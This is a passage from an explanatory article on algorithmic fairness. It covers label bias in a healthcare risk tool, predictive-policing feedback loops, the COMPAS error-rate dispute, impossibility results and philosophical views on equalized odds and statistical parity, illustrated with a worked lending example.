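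The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including their risk scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients above the 55th percentile.

The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. Race was not among its inputs, and its cost predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes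 than white patients with the same score.

The cost figures were accurate. But spending depends on whether people get care as well as on whether they need it, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, such as transport, competing demands from jobs and children, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs.

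To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
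| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The model became better at finding sick patients, though it was worse at finding expensive ones.

The study's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this came from a simulation rather than a new label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance.

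Doctors had the final say on enrolment and corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had instead enrolled the same number of patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training procedure and still left out race. This is good evidence that replacing a label can remove most of a large disparity without an explicit fairness adjustment.

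### Diagnoses as a label

A count of chronic conditions is closer to medical need than a hospital bill is, but it has a milder version of the same fault, since people usually have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much diagnosis records miss. They used data on 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw any need. Among people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diabetes diagnosis on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Five years later, only 31% of the unrecorded anaemia cases had been recorded.

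Jeong and colleagues then trained models to select which people without a diagnosis to test. Among the 10% of people each model ranked most likely to be ill, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst of its type at detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment, so a developer who used later diagnoses to compare these models would have chosen the wrong one.

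Not all the differences between groups were in the direction the cost study might suggest. Over five years, unrecorded anaemia was 14 percentage points more likely to be added to the records of non-white participants than to those of white participants, and 11 points more likely for the most deprived fifth than for the least deprived. Severity did not explain either difference. Diabetes, however, was recognised more slowly in non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. So developers have to check each condition rather than assume that a label understates illness most in the group with the worst access to care.

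A blood result is also an imperfect record of disease, because a diagnosis requires confirmation and clinical judgment as well, and blood values change. Among participants with low haemoglobin at enrolment who still had no diagnosis at a repeat assessment some years later, only 26% still had low haemoglobin.

Developers who have several possible labels may be able to compare them using little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method based on how readily a model learns each label within each group. In a test on the care-management problem, 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify cost as the biased outcome and select a better one. The method can only choose among outcomes already recorded.

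If the biased label is the only one available, the choice of features still matters, because more information can improve predictions of the wrong thing. Distance from a hospital, for example, might help to predict spending because people who live far away go less often, but a model that used it would rate them as healthier than they are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this problem for the same care-management programmes.

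### Arrests as a measure of crime

COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that some arrests are false and some crimes never lead to an arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders for the same conduct, scores calibrated to arrests will exaggerate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the usual suggestion is to use only arrests for violent crime, because people think these depend less on where the police choose to look.

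In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tried to measure the gap between police records and crime in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

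Lum and Isaac then ran the city's records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur. Each day, the algorithm picked the areas with the highest predicted crime for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

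This comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum says in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. If drug dealing takes place on a few streets, police records may be less misleading about dealing than about use. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for any police force. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to send patrols. That is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. But analysts who rely on the same police records may share its errors, so the result doesn't show that either sent patrols where the crime was.

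### How patrols create the records that confirm them

Police find more crime where they patrol. Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted areas by 20%, and fed the new records back into the algorithm. Its predictions then increasingly concentrated crime in those areas.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that such a process can run away completely, even if officers record every crime they find without prejudice. Their model has two areas, A and B, and an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, marked with its area. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area on it and put it back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball for that area. With *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> balls in the urn, and chances λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> of finding a crime on a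 visit, the probability that the next new ball is for A is:

λ<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>A</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub>)

An accurate picture of crime would require λ<sub>A</sub>/(λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>), without the *n*s. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each area. At first, B supplies about 52.4% of the new balls. Once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, it supplies 54.8% of the new balls, and its share keeps growing. In the long run, nearly all patrols go to B, although a division in proportion to crime would send only 52.4% there. If the two rates are exactly equal, the urn settles on a random division that depends on the records it started with, and the police never learn that the rates are the same.

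Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols using data from the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. By the survey estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

The correction is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If the police go to A 90% of the time, they discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Each area's records then shrink to the same 9% of what constant patrols would have found (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B), so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. In the simulations, patrols moved to about the right proportions. But the correction assumes that a patrol finds crime at its true rate in both areas. If officers stop people more readily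 in one area, the records will still be wrong.

### Checking a label against something else

The method behind both the cost study and the Oakland study is to find a second measure of the construct that does not come from the same process as the label. An auditor groups people by score and checks whether, at each score, the second measure has the same average in every group. If *H* is health and *R* is the risk score, the test in the cost study is:

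E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white]

This works like a calibration test, but with health in place of the recorded label. The cost tool roughly passed when the researchers tested it against costs but failed when they tested it against illness.

Jacobs and Wallach connect such tests with construct validity, social scientists' term for whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. They distinguish several aspects of it. The cost label lacks content validity because it mixes need with access to care. It also fails a test of predictive validity, because people with equal predicted costs are not equally healthy. They warn that convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing, can give "a false sense of security". For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests, but that agreement would not show how well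 arrests measure crime.

A second measure therefore helps only if it doesn't share the label's faults, and an auditor can't judge that without some idea of what the construct looks like. For health, researchers can get fairly close with blood tests. For drug use, they have to trust that people are more honest in surveys than with the police, which Lum and Isaac argue is likely because health officials do not make arrests. For grit or potential, there may be no measure that everyone trusts. Friedler and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a procedure is fair must assume either that observations reflect the construct space well or that groups are alike in it.

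### How far better measurement reaches

Better measurement doesn't always favour the disadvantaged group. In the cost study, Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients. The programme helped the sick, so a more accurate measure directed more help to Black patients. A bank, by contrast, lends to people who are likely to repay. If injustice has made members of B less likely to repay, an accurate measure of repayment directs loans away from them.

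A perfect count of crimes would also have societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that this bias affects what the law defines as a crime, and no survey or correction for police patrols can remove that.

A defender of the measurement view can reply that the decision-maker has chosen the wrong construct. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants applicants with high achievement at the time of admission and another that wants those with high innate potential, regardless of upbringing. If a bad school lowered an applicant's grades, the second college can treat that effect as measurement error, while the first may consider the grades accurate. A decision-maker can turn almost any complaint about injustice into one about measurement by choosing a suitable construct, but the moral disagreement then becomes a disagreement about which construct to choose.

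People also sometimes think it is fairer to use less information than they have. Mitchell and colleagues note that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that designers of a pretrial risk tool stopped counting old failures to appear in court. These records can be accurate and may still help predict what someone will do, but people leave them out because they believe a person's past should count against them for only a limited time.

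## The view that mistakes should fall equally on each group

Even a bank that measures exactly the right thing will be wrong about some people. In the lending example, applicants who would repay have an 89% chance of getting a loan if they are in group A and a 67% chance if they are in group B. On the view that mistakes should fall equally on each group, this difference makes the bank's lending unfair, even though its scores mean the same thing in both groups.

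### Error rates and equalized odds

To count mistakes, researchers use a cutoff to turn scores into yes-or-no predictions. A positive prediction means the model predicts the outcome, which is repayment in the lending example. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who get a positive prediction, and the false negative rate is the share who get a negative one. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get a positive prediction.

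| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 360 | 240 |
| Would repay and get a loan (true positive rate) | 320 (89%) | 160 (67%) |
| Would default | 240 | 360 |
| Would default but get a loan (false positive rate) | 80 (33%) | 40 (11%) |

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are wrong. For the bank, that share is 20% in both groups, since 80 of A's 400 borrowers and 40 of B's 200 default. Anyone who confused the two would think the bank's mistakes already fell equally on both groups.

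Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalized odds, which requires both rates to be the same in every group. If *Ŷ* is the prediction, *Y* the true outcome and *G* the group, then for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B)

A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires equal error rates only for *y* = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

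The main argument for this view is that lenders should bear the consequences of their own ignorance. If a lender can't tell which members of a small group will repay, a single cutoff may shut out the good borrowers along with the bad. The lender loses little by this and has little reason to learn more. Equalized odds moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the applicants to the lender, which, unlike them, can reduce it by collecting better information.

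The correction changes the decisions but not the trained model, using different cutoffs for each group and sometimes a lottery for people near them. Hardt and colleagues tried it on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for an imaginary lender that profits if at least 82% of its borrowers avoid default. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8% and equalized odds 80.2%. Equalized odds earned the least because the lender has to predict as badly for every group as it does for the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

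In the lending example, the bank can meet equalized odds by lending to a random 9/11 of A's high earners, all of B's high earners and a random 2/11 of B's low earners. The true positive rate is then 8/11 in both groups, and the false positive rate is 3/11 in both. The bank still makes 600 loans, but about 73 of them go to low earners in B instead of high earners in A. Repayment among borrowers stays at 80% in A but drops to 64% in B, and the number of repaid loans falls from 480 to about 436. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the bank now loses money.

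Equal opportunity costs less, but the most profitable way to achieve it is to close the gap by refusing a random quarter of A's high earners, while changing nothing for B.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Error rates became a public issue in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk". The table uses the figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

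| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| No new arrest but higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| New arrest but low risk (false negative rate) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Higher risk and new arrest | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the comparison in the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. This property is known as predictive parity. The company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

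Northpointe added that the error rates were of no practical use to criminal justice practitioners. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know what share of people with that score reoffend. ProPublica answered that a defendant sees the matter differently, especially one whom the tool wrongly marks as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

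ProPublica also argued that COMPAS put too many Black defendants and too few white defendants in the higher-risk category. It put 59% of Black defendants there when 51% were arrested again, and 35% of white defendants when 39% were. This is weak evidence of bias, because the bank's perfectly calibrated model also exaggerates the difference between groups. Its cutoff turns an 80% chance into a yes and a 20% chance into a no.

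The same article describes the 45% as a share of higher-risk Black defendants, which is the confusion mentioned above. The share of higher-risk defendants with no new arrest was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the mistake wrongly implies that the share was higher for Black defendants.

ProPublica's data has a more serious fault, though it doesn't affect the main finding. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that the reporters dropped people they had followed for less than two years, unless those people had a new arrest. This left nearly 1,000 extra reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. But the false positive rates stay the same, since they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change.

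Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked at defendants with no new arrest and found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. Chouldechova also worked out what this could mean for sentences. If a higher-risk label added a year in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer there on average than white defendants who would not, because the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points. (All these figures count arrests, with the faults of arrests as a measure of crime.)

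### The impossibility results

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Suppose a share *p* of a group of *N* people has the outcome. The model correctly identifies *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of the others, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are right, then the ratio of wrong to right positive predictions is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

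FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lending example, PPV is 80% in both groups, so the middle term is 1/4. The formula gives 3/2 × 1/4 × 8/9 = 1/3 for A and 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/9 for B, as in the table.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, the base rates in ProPublica's data (51% and 39%) give false positive rates of 42% and 26%. A designer can equalize two of the measures by letting the third vary, but the third may then get much worse for one group. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for white defendants while keeping predictive values equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better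 to let the predictive values differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with no cutoff. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

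The lending example shows why. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people who default and *y* the average score of people who repay. Then:

0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6 in group A

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4 in group B

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The bank's model gives people who repay an average score of 0.73 in A and 0.60 in B, and people who default an average score of 0.40 in A and 0.27 in B.

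Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. In Hedden's example of two rooms of coins, heads are equally common in both rooms, but the error rates still differ.

So perfect data does not remove the conflict. As long as base rates differ and some mistakes remain, somebody has to decide which measure matters more. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

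According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu object that calling such a result an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The mathematics shows only that some statistics conflict. Whether that conflict is also a moral dilemma depends on whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

### Why unequal error rates might be unfair

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity is about what to believe about a person, while fairness is usually about how to act. Anyone who uses risk scores to jail people has to judge how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and fairness requires applying the same judgment to everybody. The ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group may show whether the same judgment was applied to each group. In ProPublica's data, the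 ratio was about three to two for Black defendants and three to four for white defendants.

Hellman treats a difference in these ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. In the lending example, for instance, the bank uses the same cutoff for everyone and weighs the two kinds of mistake identically, but it makes two false positives for every false negative in A and one for every two in B. Babic and Johnson King, who think fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, also use this ratio as initial evidence, though it would be misleading in the bank's case.

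Hardt and colleagues are similarly cautious about equalized odds. They describe one score that combines an applicant's financial record with something that reveals ethnicity, such as the language spoken at home, and another that uses only income, which differs between ethnic groups. Only the first seems like ethnic profiling. Yet they construct the two cases so that scores, outcomes and group membership are related in exactly the same way statistically in both. The two scores therefore violate equalized odds to the same degree, and no test based only on those three things can tell the cases apart.

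Other defences start from the position of disadvantaged people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grant calls one problem "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find it hard to show this. The 80 low earners in B who would repay, for example, are as reliable as any high earner who repays, but they cannot prove it with any evidence the bank will accept.

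Lazar and Stone defend "situated predictive justice", the view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without an unreasonable loss to others. When past injustice causes the lower accuracy, people who endorse the model help to reinforce that injustice. Hedden's coins are not a counterexample to this view, because it concerns only disadvantaged groups. The view also explains why the history behind B's lower incomes might matter. But whether the bank's model is unfair on this view depends on the measure of accuracy, since the model is right about 80% of each group overall but is much worse at recognising reliable borrowers in B.

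### Different cutoffs for people with the same risk

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long objects that equalizing false positive rates means treating equally risky people differently. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip want to exclude anyone over six feet tall, for safety, but know only people's stride lengths. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. But more men are too tall overall, so the organizers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would fit (50%) and 20 of the 100 women who would (20%). To make the rates equal, they would have to turn away some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Long concludes that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness.

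In a second example, people at high risk of rearrest receive a cash payment. With COMPAS scores, equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some would miss out on money that white defendants with the same risk received. Grant and others agree that a high false positive rate is not grounds for complaint when the result is help instead of jail. This suggests that the harm a mistake does is what matters, and Long allows for that directly. If mistakes harm one group more, the cutoffs for that group should reflect the greater harm, regardless of the effect on error rates.

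The correction in the lending example illustrates Long's objection. It gives low earners in B a chance of a loan but gives none to low earners in A, who have the same 20% probability of repaying. A defender might reply that 20% describes only what the bank knows, and that the reliable low earners in B are good borrowers whom it has failed to recognise. But the same is true of the 40 reliable low earners in A, who still get no loans. Equal error rates alone do not justify favouring those in B, so the defender needs a further reason, such as a past injustice to B.

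### Procedural fairness and distributive justice

Hinsch once used error rates to measure the fairness of a procedure, but in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) he now thinks this was a mistake and gives them a different role. In the new account of procedural fairness, the only formal test for discrimination is whether predictions are equally reliable in every group. The bank passes this test because, in both A and B, 80% of the people it approves repay and 80% of those it refuses would default.

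The argument depends on what a decision-maker can know. A false positive rate describes the risk of being wrongly flagged for people who lack the outcome, but nobody would need a prediction about someone already known to lack it. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his own chance of being wrongly stopped. The security staff don't know he is harmless, so they have to estimate that chance differently, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what passengers know about themselves. A loan applicant may have no such private knowledge, and the bank may be better at judging whether the loan will be repaid.

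This is a good reply to the claim that the defendant's perspective must always take priority, but it is less convincing as an argument for making equal predictive values the only test. In Hedden's rooms, 9 of the 12 people predicted to get heads in room A do so (75%), compared with 6 of 10 in room B (60%). The procedure would therefore be discriminatory by Hinsch's test, even though it judges everyone by the true chance on their own coin. Calibration avoids this problem because it compares people with the same score, while a predictive value groups together everyone above the cutoff.

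Hinsch thinks a system can pass the test and still be unjust. Unequal error rates can still matter for distributive justice, which concerns whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is acceptable. A refused loan may harm a poor applicant far more than a well-paid one. A hiring system whose predictions are equally reliable for men and women can still leave women with few senior positions, and so with little say in decisions that affect them. Hinsch calls this an injustice in the outcome, and rejects the idea that a procedure can treat a group unfairly without treating any of its members unfairly.

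So equally reliable predictions do not settle whether B should get only a third of the bank's loans. Hinsch leaves the limit on individual burdens to common sense and a fair political process, since no statistical measure can set it.

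## The view that the effects of past injustice should not be passed on

Suppose that, in the lending example, members of B earn less because employers have discriminated against them. The bank then refuses loans to some of these underpaid people because their wages are low. On the view that the effects of past injustice should not be passed on, this makes the bank's decisions unfair, even though its data is accurate.

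Changing the algorithm may not help much. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) considers the tools courts use to assess defendants' risk. Critics usually want to remove inputs that correlate closely with race, adjust the algorithm to equalize its predictions, or abandon algorithms altogether. Mayson thinks these strategies are superficial at best, because every method of prediction uses the past to guess the future. A loan officer who checked the bank's income records by hand would refuse mostly the same people as the model does.

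### Two worldviews

What a decision-maker should do instead depends partly on why the groups look different. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about this, which they call worldviews. Both concern the construct space, which consists of the qualities the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe directly.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the measurements are nearly right. For example, if two applicants differ by 0.30 in true ability and the allowed error is 0.01, their records differ by between 0.29 and 0.31. "We're all equal" is the assumption that every group has nearly the same distribution of true ability. Friedler and colleagues express this by requiring the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions to be close to zero. This distance is the smallest average change in ability that would turn one group's distribution into the other's.

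A college whose applicants from one group have lower test scores could make either assumption. If it trusts the scores, it should give similar decisions to applicants with similar records, since they really are similar. If it thinks the groups are equal and the test distorts their abilities, it should give every group the same range of decisions. Friedler and colleagues show that each method can go wrong when the college has made the wrong assumption. If one group really is better prepared, equalizing the decisions gives some of its places to weaker applicants. If the test exaggerates a difference, treating similar scores similarly passes the exaggeration on. (Even with accurate records, a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair in their sense, because any cutoff separates some applicants who are almost identical.)

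The college could not find out which assumption is right by collecting more test scores. A gap of 100 points could come from a difference in ability, a fault in the test or both, and a thousand more applicants would show the same gap. Outside evidence can help, such as the research on how SAT verbal questions work for African-American students, but the college would still have to judge how much of the gap it explains.

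"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Friedler and colleagues allow a reading in which the groups do differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They count this as the same assumption as the factual claim that the groups are equally able, because the mathematics is the same. But better tests could refute the factual claim, while no test could refute the moral claim that a college should disregard the effects of bad schools. The lending example stipulates that the records are accurate, so a critic of the bank has to rely on the moral reading.

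### Statistical parity

The usual way to treat groups as equal is statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence. It requires a decision-maker to approve the same share of every group. If *Ŷ* is 1 for an approval and *G* is the group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

The bank could meet this standard and still make 600 loans by approving half of each group. It would lend to 300 of A's high earners, all 200 of B's high earners and 100 of B's low earners, though fewer of its borrowers would repay.

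The formula leaves out the true outcome, *Y*. This helps when the recorded outcomes are suspect, but it also lets a careless or cynical decision-maker satisfy it. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues imagined an employer who invites underqualified minority candidates to interview so that the interview list looks fair, then hires only white applicants. Friedler and colleagues reply that the formula should be applied to hiring decisions. That would rule out this scheme, but an employer could still comply by hiring minority candidates at random while choosing carefully among everyone else.

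### Innate potential and realized ability

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) describes a bank whose records show women repaying less often than men. Clerks may have given men more time to pay, so that equally reliable men and women ended up with different records. Alternatively, women may have more trouble repaying because they are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The assumption that "we're all equal", read literally, fits the first explanation but not the second.

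Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, account for the single parents by adding an earlier stage. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish the potential people are born with from the abilities they have realized by the time somebody assesses them. Measurement bias affects how those abilities are recorded, while what they call "life's bias" affects how potential develops into abilities. Life's bias includes the effects of schools, family income and being able to afford an unpaid internship.

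Groups can therefore be equal in potential but unequal in ability. Hertweck and colleagues consider a rule that a decision-maker should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. The argument for the rule is that people are not responsible for errors in their records or for injustices that held them back, so neither should keep them from getting a job or a loan.

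The word "unjust" is needed because philosophers disagree about which influences on ability are wrong. Luck egalitarians think inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them. Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, as long as social class doesn't influence them and the worst-off benefit. Others think it is never unjust for parents to read their children bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises children's IQ scores. Wage discrimination is an easier case because hardly anyone defends it. If A and B were born with the same potential, the rule requires the bank to equalize its approvals.

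Hertweck and colleagues then argue that the rule sometimes requires parity when it shouldn't and sometimes fails to require it when it should. In one of their examples, discrimination has left mothers in one group living near polluting factories, so more of their babies will develop a painful, life-shortening disorder. Doctors have a test that predicts the disorder perfectly and a prenatal treatment that cures it but causes monthly migraines. They treat more pregnancies in the group exposed to pollution. The groups had equal potential and injustice made them differ, yet nobody has a complaint, because every child gets what is best for that child. To achieve parity, the doctors would have to treat someone who didn't need it or leave someone ill.

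The other example is about drones that rescue people from floods. One group lives mostly in the city and the other in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer to live among their own group. Drones save more people in densely populated areas, so a system that maximizes lives saved might make the city group ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires more equal chances here, even though no injustice caused the difference. They admit this example is weaker than the medical one, and they would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

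The medical example convincingly shows that an unjust history is not enough to justify parity. The decision's effects on people also matter. A loan is a little like the treatment, since it helps people who can repay it and may harm people who can't. But the bank's predictions are far from perfect, and the 80 low earners in B who would repay have a complaint.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, propose a weaker requirement than parity. Approval rates may differ between groups, but by no more than the groups differ in the quality that matters. If *C* is 1 for people who truly have that quality:

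|P(*Ŷ* = 1 | A) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | B)| ≤ |P(*C* = 1 | A) − P(*C* = 1 | B)|

They call a violation of this limit disparity amplification. If what you see is what you get, then *C* is actual repayment, and the limit in the lending example is 20 percentage points. If everyone is equal, the limit is zero.

| Lending policy | Gap in approvals | Amplifies, if what you see is what you get | Amplifies, if we're all equal |
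|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 33 points | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | 9 points | No | Yes |
| Statistical parity | None | No | No |

The bank's single cutoff fails under both assumptions, so a critic can object to its loans without taking a position on why B's incomes are lower.

Equalized odds never amplifies a disparity if the records are accurate. A group's approval rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate. When both error rates are the same in A and B, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives:

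gap in approvals = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

The difference in brackets can't be larger than 1. In the correction described earlier, it is 8/11 − 3/11 = 5/11, which reduces a 20-point gap to 9 points.

Predictive parity, by contrast, sets no upper limit. The bank described earlier, which scores people by group alone, lends to everyone in A and nobody in B. If it instead rejected a few people in A who repay at B's rate and lent to a few in B who repay at A's rate, its predictions would be equally reliable in both groups. This is a serious problem for Hinsch's proposal to make equally reliable predictions the only formal test for discrimination.

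Staying within the limit doesn't prove that a model is fair. Yeom and Tschantz describe a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, but gives both groups the same share of positive predictions. They intend the test as a way to find problems and warn that forcing a model to pass it would treat "the symptom rather than the cause".

They also show that parity limits accuracy when the groups really differ. If their repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points, even a bank that knew in advance who would repay would be right about at most 90% of applicants, averaged over the two groups.

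Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often true. They suggest choosing a number α between 0 and 1 for the share of the observed gap that reflects a real difference, and allowing decisions to differ by at most α times the gap. If α were 0.5 in the lending example, approvals could differ by up to 10 points, and the equalized odds policy would pass. They would set α through "social research and public dialogue". Research can help establish how much of a gap comes from faulty records. But if wage discrimination caused the gap, all of it is real, and people have to decide how much of it the bank should disregard.

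### Individual and group measures

Binns argues that the choice between assumptions about why groups differ matters more than the choice between group and individual fairness. Group fairness compares outcomes across groups, while individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Researchers often say that decision-makers must choose between the two, but Binns argues that either kind of measure can express either assumption.

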